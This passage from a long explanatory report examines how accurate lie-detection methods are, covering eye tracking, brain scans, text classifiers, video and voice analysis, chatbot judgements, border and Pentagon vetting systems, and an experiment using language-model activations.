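|---|---|---|---|
| Eye tracking, support vector machine | 90% | 100% | 95% |
| Eye tracking, XGBoost | 100% | 50% | 74% |
| Eye tracking, random forest | 90% | 40% | 64% |
| Polygraph (34 people) | 88% | 88% | 88% |

The 95% comes from the best of three classifiers, and the researchers seem to have chosen its settings using the same 39 people they used to measure its accuracy. The other two classifiers flagged at least half of the innocent people from the same eye data. A reliable signal should not depend so heavily on the choice of algorithm, so accuracy would probably be lower in a new group of participants. The comparison with the polygraph is also uneven. The eye-tracking test covered seven details, with three rounds of pictures for each, while the polygraph test covered four details once and the examiner scored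 only the skin channel.

The direction of the effect may also vary. Guilty participants tended to look longer at the details of the theft, although the researchers had thought they might look away to avoid detection. In earlier research that Celniak and colleagues cite, people lying about a familiar face looked at it fewer times than at a new one. Pupils widen both when people hide what they know and when they reveal it. *Effects of deception on pupils, blinks, fixations, and response times* notes that hiding a chosen card and pretending to have chosen a different one produce different eye movements. A classifier trained on one kind of deception may therefore fail on another.

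### Brain scans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which occur a few seconds after part of the brain becomes more active. Researchers have people lie in response to some questions and answer others truthfully, then subtract the average brain activity during truths from the average during lies. Averaging over many people can show that a region is generally more active during lies.

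That result is of limited use for judging a single suspect, because people's brains differ and two groups can differ on average even if many individuals don't show the difference. Keller-McNulty and colleagues noted that early studies found only a partial correlation between deception and brain activity in groups, and that later work predicted individuals' responses poorly. The 90% and 76% results that Kanwisher describes came from laboratory volunteers.

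It is also hard to know what the scanner has detected. Extra brain activity during a lie may reflect mental effort, which honest people make too, or memory. In the experiment with the ring and the watch, volunteers lied only about the object they had taken, so a scanner that detected only recognition would have seemed to detect lies. If volunteers earn money by deceiving someone, every lie is also a selfish choice, so a classifier trained on such lies might flag someone who honestly keeps the larger share of some money. Researchers can check for this by testing the classifier on selfish choices that involve no deception.

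Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages through electrodes on the scalp. It locates brain activity much less precisely than fMRI but tracks changes within milliseconds. Researchers mostly combine it with the concealed information test and look for the P300, a brain wave that begins roughly 300 milliseconds after someone sees a rare and meaningful item. A larger P300 for the stolen ring than for the other jewellery suggests recognition. Like the polygraph version, this test can show that a person knows about the ring but not how they learned of it. *Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field* explains that criminal investigators still prefer skin and breathing measurements because EEG signals are faint compared with the background noise.

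### Countermeasures

Most of these accuracy figures come from people who had not been trained to beat the test. The National Research Council noted that people can deliberately alter every signal the polygraph records. In some laboratory experiments, liars who did so passed. The council could not establish whether a well-trained examiner would notice. It was most worried about spies, who have strong reasons to learn these methods and the resources to practise them.

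Countermeasures can also make brain scans less accurate. *Lying in the scanner* (Ganis et al., 2011) used fMRI to detect concealed knowledge. The method identified everyone who was concealing knowledge when they did nothing to resist, but only 33% of them when they used simple countermeasures that an observer would not see.

Converus says its rapid questions "virtually eliminate" the effect of countermeasures on EyeDetect, but this is the company's own assessment. Celniak and colleagues did not teach countermeasures to the participants in their experiment, but the polygraph examiner saw signs of them on five of the 39 charts and excluded those people. Counting those five as inconclusive lowers the polygraph's accuracy from 88% to 77% (30 of 39 people). Two of the five were innocent, so an examiner who treated countermeasures as a sign of guilt would have wrongly accused them.

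## How accurate is AI that analyses words?

A text classifier needs only a written statement or a transcript, with no electrodes, cameras or scanners. One program can check thousands of statements, including old ones by people who don't know anyone is checking. Loconte and colleagues reviewed research up to the end of 2025 and found that such programs were right 74.4% of the time on average. That is far better than the 54% people manage without help. But accuracy varies a lot between kinds of statement, and some of the highest scores come from programs that had learned to recognise something other than lying.

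### How a program learns to sort statements

Researchers start by collecting statements and labelling them truthful or deceptive. In *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models*, Loconte, Russo and colleagues (2023) used 5,506 personal stories, about half of them invented. The people who invented stories each read a short summary of an experience and wrote an account to fit it. One summary described an evening at a concert. The person who had been there mentions a drive to Red Rocks, "banjoes and mandolins" and the musician Phil Lesh. The person who invented an account mentions "my favorite artist" and uses "incredibly" four times.

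Software then turns each story into numbers. The simplest way is to count how often each word appears and ignore their order. Researchers can also count words by category, such as first-person pronouns or words about time, because theories of lying predict that liars use more or fewer of them.

Next, a classifier learns how much each count should matter. A common type, logistic regression, multiplies each count *x* by a weight *w*, adds the results to a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability:

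score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

probability of deception = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. If "incredibly" appears mostly in invented stories, it gets a positive weight. The pattern might reflect how people embellish, or just one writer's habit.

Word counts treat "boyfriend" and "partner" as unrelated. Embeddings avoid this by representing each word or passage as a long list of numbers, chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. A classifier can then apply what it has learned about one word to others like it.

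Researchers can also take a language model already trained on a huge body of text and train it further on labelled statements, which is called fine-tuning. Loconte, Russo and colleagues fine-tuned FLAN-T5, a free Google model, by running it through the training statements three times.

Prompting a chatbot takes much less work. The researcher describes the task in ordinary words, pastes in a statement and asks whether the writer is lying. The prompt may include a few labelled examples, but the chatbot gets no further training.

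Finally, researchers test the program on statements it has not seen. They often divide the collection into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. They also need to keep all of a person's statements in the same part. Otherwise, the program can score well by recognising someone's writing style, much as Heo and Hwang's polygraph network could probably recognise volunteers' pulses. Loconte, Russo and colleagues did this with 2,500 opinions, five from each person.

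A program that passes this test can handle new statements from the same collection, but it may still fail on statements that other researchers collected in another way. In the 2026 review, Loconte and colleagues found that only 24% of models had been tested on such statements.

### What the average includes

The 74.4% figure is the average accuracy of 3,653 models tested on 97 datasets. It applies to equal numbers of lies and truths, so guessing would score 50%. The 95% confidence interval for this average is 71.2% to 77.4%, but the accuracy of individual models varied far more.

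Few of the 289 reports in the review concern anything like a police interview. About 42% concern fake reviews of hotels, restaurants or products. (The review lists the exclusion of fake reviews as a limitation, but its counts include 120 reports on them.) Another 16% concern accounts of past events, and 8% concern spam emails or text messages. In 82% of the reports, the statements were in English.

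The models also did badly when one kind of statement was rare. Their average accuracy was 83.6% when 90% of statements had the same label, but a program that always gave the more common label would have been right 90% of the time.

Loconte and colleagues estimated how accuracy changes with the design of a study while holding the other features constant:

| Feature of the study | Estimated accuracy |
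|---|---|
| Experiments conducted in person | 62% |
| Experiments conducted online | 80.5% |
| Researchers could fully verify the statements | 82% |
| Researchers told people to lie but could not check what they wrote | 88% |
| Researchers inferred the labels from evidence such as verdicts | 77% |
| Tested on other statements from the same dataset | 81% |
| Tested on a different dataset | 76% |
| Older statistical classifiers | 80% |
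| Fine-tuned language models such as BERT | 83% |
| Large language models, mostly prompted | 79% |

(Most of these figures are above 74.4% partly because they include datasets with unequal numbers of lies and truths.)

The biggest gap in the table is between in-person and online experiments. Loconte and colleagues suggest that online studies do better because they provide more training data. In-person experiments had a median of 277 statements, compared with about 1,000 for online ones. But the two kinds of study also differ in other ways, and the in-person estimate is very imprecise. Its interval runs from 45% to 76%, which includes both the accuracy of guessing and the overall average. This estimate is still the most relevant one for anyone who wants to question suspects or officials face to face, and it gives little reason to expect 74% accuracy.

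Accuracy was almost 6 points higher when researchers had told people to lie and trusted them to do it than when they could fully verify the statements. This is also surprising, because mislabelled statements should normally lower a classifier's measured accuracy. Loconte and colleagues suggest that telling people to lie may separate truth from deception more cleanly. If so, the classifiers had an easier task than they would in real life, where people mix lies into mostly true accounts.

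One estimate that I left out of the table shows how cautiously to read these adjusted figures.

For labels that rested on weak evidence, such as other people's impressions, the analysis produced an accuracy of 12.8%. This figure is probably misleading, since it would mean that anyone could be right 87% of the time by reversing the programs' verdicts. Almost all of these labels belonged to statements from websites, so the analysis could not separate the effect of bad labels from the effect of the source.

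### Learning the source instead of the lie

The most popular dataset in the field contains 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels, half of them fake. A quarter of the reports that Loconte and colleagues examined used this dataset or a closely related one. Researchers took the genuine reviews from TripAdvisor and paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to write the fakes. The fake and genuine reviews therefore differ in who wrote them, where and why, as well as in honesty.

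*Confounds and overestimations in fake review detection* (Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson, 2022) measured how much it can help a classifier if the honest and fake reviews come from different sources. The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website for research volunteers, and asked those who owned phones to review one they liked and one they disliked. Some wrote honestly, while others praised the phone they disliked or criticised the one they liked. Another group wrote fake reviews of phones they had never owned. The researchers also collected Amazon reviews from verified buyers, which they assumed were honest, and matched them to the volunteers' reviews by phone and star rating as far as they could.

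They then trained the same kind of classifier on different combinations:

| How fake and honest reviews differed | Accuracy on positive reviews | Accuracy on negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty only | 60% | 70% |
| Honesty and phone ownership | 66% | 74% |
| Honesty and website | 87% | 84% |
| Honesty, ownership and website | 88% | 88% |

When all the fakes came from Prolific and all the honest reviews from Amazon, accuracy rose by 14 to 27 percentage points. The classifier could improve this much without detecting any lies, because Prolific volunteers used the words "smartphone" and "camera" more often than Amazon customers did, whether or not the volunteers were lying. A classifier trained on these reviews can learn that "smartphone" indicates a fake, and would then tend to flag an honest volunteer who used the word.

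Soldner and colleagues checked this by using the classifier to separate honest Prolific reviews from honest Amazon reviews. It did almost exactly as well as it had when the Prolific reviews were fake. Some of the Amazon reviews may have been fake, since sellers can get around the verified-purchase label, but that would not explain why two supposedly honest groups were so easy to tell apart.

A dataset of 236 book reviews has an even more obvious flaw, because its fake and genuine reviews are about different books. Samaradiwakara, de Silva and Lobb (2026), in *Semantics of Subterfuge*, found that several fine-tuned models scored 100% on it. They attributed this to word differences reported in earlier work. "Thriller" appeared only in the fake reviews and "Stephen" only in the genuine ones, which covered famous authors, including Stephen King.

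Samaradiwakara and colleagues also tested chatbots, and the comparison suggests that these giveaways matter a lot. They reported F1 scores, which combine the two kinds of error and are usually close to accuracy when lies and truths are equally common. On the hotel reviews, the best fine-tuned model scored 92.5%, while GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, scored 60% without examples. On the book reviews, GPT-4o scored 56% without examples and 88–92% with four labelled ones.

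A chatbot without examples has no way to learn that "thriller" indicates a fake in one particular dataset. Its lower score may therefore be closer to what software can infer from the writing itself, and the higher scores may not show that fine-tuning and examples greatly improve lie detection.

### New topics and new languages

Testing a model on a different dataset from the one it was trained on lowers accuracy by 4.7 percentage points on average, but Loconte and colleagues also cite studies in which accuracy fell to chance. In one case, a model that could detect false opinions failed on false statements about people's plans.

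The average probably looks better because some supposedly different datasets are quite similar. *UNIDECOR* (2023) describes experiments with models trained on one dataset and tested on others. A model trained on the Chicago hotel reviews scored 0.76 (out of 1) at identifying deception in another collection of reviews. A model trained on the second collection scored only 0.66 on the hotel reviews. Most models did worse outside their own dataset, and transfer worked best between datasets of the same kind.

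Models fail on new topics partly because the same cue can be a sign of honesty on one topic and of deception on another. Loconte, Russo and colleagues found that concrete words were a sign of honesty when people described their plans, but of deception when they gave opinions. A classifier trained only on plans would therefore mistake concrete words in an opinion for a sign of honesty. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019) had already concluded that useful features tend to be specific to particular collections of text rather than general markers of deception.

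Language and culture cause similar reversals. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) cites research in which liars from individualistic cultures used "I" less than truth-tellers did, while liars from collectivist cultures used it more. It also cites evidence that accounts given in a second language are simpler and less detailed, so they resemble lies even when they are true. A classifier trained on native speakers could therefore wrongly flag many honest immigrants or foreign officials.

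### Is there really a ceiling at 70–75%?

Loconte and colleagues propose that detecting lies from words has an accuracy ceiling of about 70–75%. They point out that 25 years of better software have barely raised accuracy. Embeddings were only 1.5 points more accurate than hand-chosen language features, and slightly less accurate than simple word counts. Several unrelated methods seem to stop at about the same level. Loconte and colleagues note that people who score statements by hand reach about 70%, and that interviews designed to make lying harder reach 71%.

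The methods may not converge at 70–75% accuracy, because the corrected estimates in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* and by Mac Giolla and Luke put hand scoring and the demanding interviews below 60%.

The best achievable accuracy could also be higher or lower than the 74.4% average. That average includes simple models that researchers built only for comparison, which lower it, and fake-review models that had learned to recognise a review's source, which raise it.

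#### Does the limit belong to language?

Words alone must impose some limit, because liars and honest people sometimes write the same thing. Suppose half of all statements are lies. A perfect classifier would know how often liars and truth-tellers produce every possible text, and would always choose the likelier group. Its accuracy would be:

highest possible accuracy = ½ + D/2

*D* is the total variation distance, a measure of how much the two groups' texts differ. It is 0 if each text is equally common in both groups and 1 if no text appears in both. A ceiling of 75% would mean *D* is 0.5.

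But *D* depends on the question. If an investigator asks "Did you take the money?" and everyone answers "No", *D* is 0, and no program can do better than guessing if it has only the transcript. If the investigator asks for a detailed account of the evening, the guilty and the innocent may give quite different answers. There is therefore no reason to expect the same maximum accuracy for every kind of statement.

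Velutharambath and colleagues provide the best evidence that the limit can be very low. They asked people to write persuasive arguments about factual claims, such as whether camels store water or fat in their humps, and labelled an argument deceptive if the writer did not believe it. In later versions of the experiment, they recorded people's beliefs before and after writing, in case the writers had persuaded themselves.

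None of the usual language cues had a statistically significant link to deception in any of the three resulting datasets, two German and one English. Classifiers and fine-tuned models that did well on other datasets scored close to chance on these. They scored about 0.7–0.8 on one of the other datasets, a collection of opinions.

Prompted chatbots did no better. They called most arguments truthful, and so did larger models. The researchers had told the chatbots that the writer's intention mattered more than factual accuracy, but the chatbots' explanations showed that they often treated correct facts as a sign of honesty. Asking them to reason step by step made them call too many arguments deceptive instead.

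Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that earlier successes came largely from how researchers had collected the data. Their results support this for arguments about general knowledge. They are less informative about alibis, because such arguments don't require the writer to invent an experience or keep a story consistent. The writers also had little to lose and were all asked to be persuasive, so their texts might be more like a lawyer's brief than a suspect's statement.

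#### Does it belong to the data?

There is stronger evidence that the data limit accuracy. After Loconte and colleagues accounted for the study features in the table, about 87% of the remaining variation was between datasets and 13% between reports. The choice of statements therefore mattered much more than each team's choice of software.

The datasets with real stakes are also small or hard to label. Samaradiwakara and colleagues tested models on statements from 35 Italian criminal hearings. DistilBERT, a small model from 2019, got the best score, 72%.

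They also used transcripts of the 121 American trial clips that Pérez-Rosas and colleagues collected. One fine-tuned model scored 78% on a single test, but averaged 61% when the researchers repeated the test on ten different portions of the data. The first test used only about 13 transcripts, so one more mistake would lower the accuracy by almost 8 points.

GPT-4o did best on the trial transcripts. It averaged 54% without examples and 78% when the prompt included the four most similar labelled transcripts. The gain may be inflated, because some trials supplied more than one clip and the most similar examples may have come from the same trial. The labels depend largely on trial outcomes, so such an example could reveal the answer. A fairer test would put all the clips from a trial in either the pool of examples or the test set.

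#### Or do the methods need to improve?

The review provides little evidence about what the strongest language models can do. Its literature searches, in March 2025 and January 2026, covered work up to the end of 2025. Only 12 of the reports in its calculation used large language models, and most of those prompted the models without fine-tuning them. Fine-tuned models generally did better, although the giveaways in some datasets may explain part of their advantage.

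Newer studies have not clearly exceeded this ceiling. Samaradiwakara and colleagues published their comparison in July 2026, but they fine-tuned only small, older models and prompted GPT-4o and several smaller chatbots. Asking the chatbots to reason first often made them worse at detecting lies. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), which also covered video, reported a similar result. *DeceptionX* (2026) describes a newer trained model that uses video and sound as well as words. It reached an F1 score of 73%, but was right only 56% of the time in one difficult test on an unfamiliar dataset.

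None of these studies fine-tuned one of the strongest current models on a large collection of verified lies, so it is too early to treat 75% as a permanent limit. However, a more capable model will not necessarily exceed it. If models can do well on the training data mostly by recognising websites or topics, a more capable model may become better at recognising those rather than at detecting lies.

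Loconte and colleagues want researchers to combine their data into a large multilingual collection and train a general model of deception on it. They also recommend fixing a model in advance and then testing it on newly collected statements. If a strong model trained this way still got no further than about 75% accuracy on unfamiliar topics, even with verified labels and no giveaways, that would be much better evidence that the words themselves limit accuracy.

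## Does adding voice and video help?

If a suspect answers only "No", a transcript gives software almost nothing to analyze, whereas a video also records the person's voice and face. But this extra information can also lower accuracy. A perfect classifier would ignore whatever was useless, but real ones are often trained on a few hundred clips or fewer, so each added measurement is another chance to mistake a coincidence for a sign of lying. In the most useful comparison so far, adding sound and video to the words greatly improved accuracy on courtroom clips but reduced it on a better-controlled set of lies.

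### What the software measures

Older systems measure features that researchers chose in advance. The video features include facial action units, which are movements of particular facial muscles, such as raising the eyebrows or tightening the lips. The software can also track gaze, head movements and hand gestures. The audio features are pitch, speaking rate and how the voice's energy is spread across frequencies.

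Newer systems use neural networks to find the features that matter. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Miah, Anika and colleagues used three existing networks to turn transcripts, sound and video frames into long lists of numbers. They joined the lists and trained small networks to classify them as truths or lies. This method can pick up patterns that nobody thought to look for, but it makes it harder to tell what the network has learned.

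### Micro-expressions

Much of the interest in faces comes from the psychologist Paul Ekman's theory of micro-expressions. HTX, a Singapore government agency that develops security technology, describes them as involuntary facial movements that last less than half a second. According to the theory, a smuggler trying to look calm may briefly widen their eyes and raise their eyebrows. A fast camera might catch movements that a border guard could easily miss.

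Even if hidden fear leaks out in this way, an honest traveller may be hiding fear too. The researcher Jonathan Gratch makes a similar point about smiles in an article on I-Connect007, a trade site. His team found that people smile for many reasons besides happiness, and he advises buyers to be wary of companies and governments that claim to predict intentions from faces.

The evidence for the theory is also weak. The Intercept (2020) reports that scientists have repeatedly challenged Ekman's work as unreliable, partly because of its methods. The Skeptic's *Digital deception detection doesn't work*, an opinion piece from December 2026, finds no compelling evidence that micro-expressions work as Ekman described or that training people to spot them helps. The theory may still be true, but it is a poor basis for a product that accuses people of lying.

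Police have trained on the theory anyway. The Intercept describes courses taught by one of 50 people whom researchers associated with Ekman had named "experts in deception". The researchers chose the 50 by testing thousands of people, so some of them may have scored well by luck.

### The video datasets

The best-known video dataset is a set of 121 courtroom clips collected by Pérez-Rosas and colleagues, with labels that depend largely on verdicts. Even if every label were correct, the set is too small to measure accuracy precisely. A score of 80% on 121 clips has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Many teams have tested systems on these clips, so the best published score is probably partly luck.

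Some people also appear in several clips, so a program may recognise a defendant's face, clothes or courtroom from training and repeat the label it learned.

The Miami University Deception Detection Database largely avoids this. Philosophy bear (2026), in *Lie detection and language models*, a blogger's account of an experiment with the database, explains how its creators made it. They recruited 80 people, with equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women. Each person chose someone they liked and someone they disliked, then made four statements:

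| | Person they liked | Person they disliked |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | "I like them" | "I dislike them" |
| Lie | "I dislike them" | "I like them" |

Because each speaker contributed two truths and two lies, half of them positive and half negative, it doesn't help a program to recognise the speaker or notice whether the statement is kind. One man's file contained the same statement twice, which leaves 319 usable clips out of 320. The main weakness is that the speakers lied on instruction and had little to lose.

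Two other collections have similar names but different contents. According to *DeceptionX*, Bag of Lies has 325 laboratory clips, split almost evenly between truths and lies. Box of Lies has 1,049 clips from a game show, but 862 of them have the same label, so a program that always gave that label would be right 82% of the time.

### What sound and pictures added

Miah and colleagues tested many systems on both the courtroom clips and the Miami clips. The table shows the accuracy of some of them.

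| System | Information used | Courtroom clips | Miami clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | Words | 64% | 64% |
| Small convolutional network | Sound | 61% | 60% |
| Small convolutional network | Video | 82% | 54% |
| Small convolutional network | All three | 83% | 60% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | Words | 76% | 68% |
| GPT-4o with labelled examples | Words | 80% | 56% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video, no examples | Video | 52% | 50% |
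| Qwen2-VL, fine-tuned | Words and video | 72% | 56% |

Adding sound and video raised the small network's accuracy by 19 points on the courtroom clips, with almost all of the gain coming from the video, but lowered it by about 4 points on the Miami clips. A second kind of small network gained 8 points on the courtroom clips and lost 4 on the Miami ones. The best Miami score came from RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that used only the words.

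Miah and colleagues suggest that the courtroom lies were unrehearsed and produced visible signs, while the Miami speakers could mask theirs. That is possible, since a murder defendant has more to hide than a volunteer talking about a roommate. But the network received whole video frames, including the background, and they seem to have divided the clips at random, so the same person could appear in both the training and test clips. The network could therefore have recognised people or courtrooms, which would work on the courtroom clips but not on the Miami ones. Researchers could check this by blurring the backgrounds and testing only on people from trials that the network had never seen.

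The larger multimodal models, which accept video or sound as well as text, did little better than guessing on the Miami clips. They also missed much of what was on screen. For example, LLaVA-NeXT-Video described a woman in a courtroom clip as composed, with "minimal hand gestures", but human annotators had recorded complex hand movements, raised eyebrows and repeated nods.

One reason is that these models process few frames. Qwen2-VL was trained on video sampled at two frames per second. At that rate, an expression that lasts a fifth of a second would fall between frames 60% of the time. The small networks used at least ten frames per second, so at least one frame would show it.

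A higher frame rate may not help much, though. Miah and colleagues also gave some models the hand-coded descriptions of facial expressions and gestures, so the models didn't have to detect these in the video. The descriptions raised GPT-4o's score on the courtroom clips by only about 1.4 points when it had a few labelled examples, and they made two smaller models worse. Fine-tuning the smaller models on the descriptions raised one's accuracy by 3 points and left the other's unchanged.

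Miah and colleagues got their highest score, 92%, with a fine-tuned language model on the Chicago hotel reviews. The truthful and fake reviews came from different sources, which probably explains much of that score.

### Chatbots that suspect almost everyone

Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (In)Efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments*, ran 12 experiments in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged whether people in recordings were lying. They told the model to adopt different identities, or personas, and varied the topic, the length of the recordings and the share of liars. Some recordings had only sound, while others also had video.

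The model did best on statements about friends, where it was right 57.5% of the time. It leaned toward judging those statements truthful, as people tend to, and did so about 72% of the time. In interrogations about cheating, it leaned the other way and judged more than three-quarters of the people to be lying. On one set of interviews that human judges get right more than 70% of the time, the model did worse than chance. Its accuracy fell to 15.9% when the share of liars was realistic.

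A simpler explanation for that last figure than the model having learned to detect honesty and call it lying is that it labeled almost everyone a liar. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), a university press release about the research, describes an experiment in which the model correctly identified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths. With equal numbers of each, it would be right about 53% of the time. If one person in ten were lying, it would be right only 26% of the time, and about 10.6% of the people it flagged would be liars, compared with 10% of people picked at random.

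The more than 19,000 "AI participants" mentioned in the press release were all one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, given different instructions. The large number makes the estimates for that model more precise but provides no evidence about other models. Google released Gemini 1.5 Flash in 2024 as a small, fast model, and by late 2026 it was several generations old. Its guilty verdicts in interrogations are a good reason to test a chatbot before using it, but weak evidence of what the best current models can do.

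Researchers have since trained models specifically to detect lies on video. *ThinkDeception* (2026) trains a model to reason step by step about mismatches between a person's face and voice, such as a tense face with a cheerful voice. The paper reports the best scores yet on the usual datasets. However, *DecepGPT* (2026) warns that on such small datasets a model can memorise the examples, rely on a shortcut in one type of input, or make up reasons for its verdict. A plausible explanation from the model is therefore not evidence that its verdict is right.

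Current general-purpose models may do much better with words alone. Philosophy bear reports up to 94% accuracy with the Miami statements when the model had enough information.

### Borders and airports

In 2018, the European Union began a trial of iBorderCtrl, a €4.5 million system for questioning travellers. *AI Lie Detector?* (Meyer, 2018) describes how it was supposed to work in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Before the trip, travellers would upload their passport, visa and proof of funds. A computer-animated border guard would then ask their name, age and reason for travelling, while software analysed webcam video of their faces for micro-expressions. If the software flagged a possible lie, the animated guard would become more "skeptical". At the border, officials would recheck travellers rated as risky.

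When the trial began, the developers had tested the lie detector on a few dozen people at most, and it was right 76% of the time. If they tested 30 people, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from little better than chance to about 90%. The developers hoped to reach 85%. At that accuracy, if the system were equally accurate for liars and honest travellers, it would wrongly flag 15 of every 100 honest travellers.

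University of Arizona researchers developed a similar system for the US border, a kiosk called AVATAR. An animated agent questions travellers while sensors record their voice, eyes and movements. A kiosk can ask everyone the same questions in the same way, which human guards can't, so people's reactions are easier to compare. But tests with volunteers who pretend to smuggle something don't show how well it would catch real smugglers.

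The US Transportation Security Administration launched a behaviour-detection programme in 2007 that trained airport staff to look for possible terrorists using 94 criteria, including micro-expressions. The Skeptic reports that the agency deployed the programme without scientific evidence that it could work, that it cost $900 million between 2007 and 2013, and that it led to racial profiling. An AI trained on the staff's decisions would learn whom they found suspicious, and could repeat their prejudices at every airport that used it.

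### Commercial products

Some companies ignore faces and voices. Two CIA veterans, Phil Houston and Susan Carnicero, helped found CyberQ, which sells a chatbot that reads transcripts. Houston claims it detects misleading statements with 92% accuracy, according to *AI-powered lie detectors can help tell if you're lying*, a Bloomberg story in The Star. CyberQ markets the chatbot to hedge funds that study executives' calls with investors, and to employers and investigators.

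CyberQ's chatbot looks for phrases such as "To be perfectly honest", failure to answer the question, and answers that are too specific. Treating specific answers as a sign of lying conflicts with much of the research on verbal cues, in which truthful people usually give more detail. CyberQ trained the chatbot on hundreds of examples, including police interviews with O.J. Simpson and congressional testimony by Jeffrey Skilling, the chief executive of Enron. The underlying language model's training data probably already included accounts of these cases, so if the company tested the chatbot on similarly famous ones, the chatbot could have given the right answers without detecting any lies.

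The company also had trouble finding true statements that sounded deceptive, which it needed to reduce false accusations. One rare example was an interview with Aaron Quinn, a Californian whose girlfriend really had been kidnapped. Without many such examples, nobody can reliably measure how often the chatbot would wrongly classify someone like him as deceptive. The chatbot can also return the verdict "follow-up needed", and leaving those cases out of the count would raise the reported accuracy. Houston himself recommends using it to focus an investigation rather than to settle one.

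Other sellers propose much broader uses. Carahsoft, a reseller, suggests using a product called Deceptio.ai to screen job applicants and foreign researchers, monitor employees' messages, and detect denial in patients. These groups differ so much in what they might lie about and how they talk that a single accuracy figure, even one reported honestly, couldn't apply to all of them.

### The Pentagon's new polygraph

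The US Department of Defense uses polygraphs to vet staff and wants to automate them. Its Defense Innovation Unit, which looks for useful commercial technology, asked companies for sensors that don't touch the person and software that could replace human scorers. DefenseScoop's *Defense Department moving to automate polygraph processes* reports that the department had a backlog of security clearances and that the unit was also interested in software that analyses language.

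In 2023, the unit chose two companies to build prototypes. Stanciuc (2026) describes both companies' work in *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff*. Presage Technologies says it needs only ordinary cameras to measure a person's breathing and heart rate. The prototype from Altec Research monitors how people move their heads, how warm the skin of their faces is and how active their pores are.

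The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency runs background checks for the federal government. In 2024, it asked universities about a system that would combine body sensors with analysis of the person's language and use both to direct the interview. According to the agency's notice, experts would also explore large language models for this purpose.

The agency was also studying EyeDetect, Converus's eye-tracking test. According to Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon's vetting modernization*, trials at the Defense Intelligence Agency had given mixed results by 2022. The agency's polygraph centre then commissioned a government laboratory to write its own scoring algorithm, and Congress added $3 million for the research. A Converus executive told The Intercept (2023) that lobbying had focused on changing federal rules to allow alternatives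 to the polygraph. Biometric Update found that, as of 2025, the main directives on security clearances did not authorise anyone to use eye-movement scores as evidence.

In its 2027 budget request, the agency asked for $30.3 million over five years for a programme called Polygraph+ or Polygraph Next. It wants to use contactless sensors and AI scoring to vet staff and detect "insider threats", meaning employees who might leak secrets or do other harm. Congress had not approved the request when Stanciuc reported on it in September 2026.

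The Pentagon was then using polygraphs to hunt for people who had leaked to the press. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, notes that about 50 officers on the Joint Staff had taken the tests after news coverage of depleted US weapons stockpiles. Marion Oswald, a law professor, feared that officials would use new lie detectors more as a psychological prop than as a scientific tool. A machine used this way wouldn't need to be accurate, because fear of the test may be enough to make an officer confess.

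*Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026) describes declassified slides and earlier official statements about AI tools that would analyse text, voices and faces to estimate how trustworthy someone is. The Pentagon had been preparing these tools as of July 2026. Defense News asked the agency to respond to critics, including scientists and national security lawyers, who had warned that such analysis lacked scientific support. Days later, the agency appeared to distance itself from some of the tools.

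The agency replied on September 30. It said that "active research and development" in its "Modernizing Polygraph" effort did not include generative AI or large language models. It also ruled out micro-expressions, the coding of facial movements, and voice analysis, but said it would keep monitoring these technologies in case they became useful. Those exclusions make sense given the evidence on micro-expressions and the poor record of voice stress analysis.

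But the agency did not address another kind of AI in the slides, which Sternstein reports researchers had been developing to scan speech and writing for "deceptive speech" patterns. A classifier that counts words is neither generative nor a large language model, so the agency could develop one without contradicting its statement. The statement also doesn't rule out cameras that measure heart rate or skin temperature from a person's face, because that isn't micro-expression analysis. Such a camera could make a polygraph test cheaper and less obvious to the person taking it, but it wouldn't make the results easier to interpret.

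## Could accuracy rise sharply?

In 25 years, better software has barely raised the accuracy of text classifiers above 70–75%, and adding sound and video has not reliably helped. A much better detector would probably need information that today's detectors don't use, such as how a particular person usually talks, or where their phone was on the night of a theft. One small experiment that used a person's other statements reached 94% accuracy. But liars can prepare, and chatbots can now help them do it.

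### Knowing the person

Some honest people ramble and others are terse, so a detector that applies the same standard to everyone can misclassify personal style as lying. Comparing a statement with the same person's other statements, a method called baselining, might improve accuracy.

Philosophy bear tried this in August 2026 with transcripts of the Miami clips, in which people say, truthfully or falsely, that they like or dislike someone. Human observers who watched the videos were right 51.8% of the time.

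As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every word as a long list of numbers, called activations. Philosophy bear fed the transcripts to Ministral-3-8B, a small model trained only to predict the next word, and averaged the 4,096 activations from its middle layer over each statement. Philosophy bear then trained a logistic regression to identify lies from these averages, rather than asking a chatbot for its opinion. Kind and unkind statements had separate regressions, and every test used speakers who were not in the training data. For comparison, Philosophy bear also trained classifiers on simple word counts.

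| Information available | Accuracy with activations | Accuracy with word counts |
|---|---|---|
| One statement | 74.8% | 67.3% |
| Two statements by one speaker, exactly one of them a lie | 87.4% | 76.7% |
| The same, plus another truth and another lie by that speaker, both labelled | 94.3% | 85.4% |

ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, a far larger model, picked out the lie in 69.2% of the pairs when asked directly. A model's activations can therefore contain information that it doesn't use in its answers. Part of the gap may also arise because the regression was trained on labelled statements by about 70 other speakers, while ChatGPT apparently was not.

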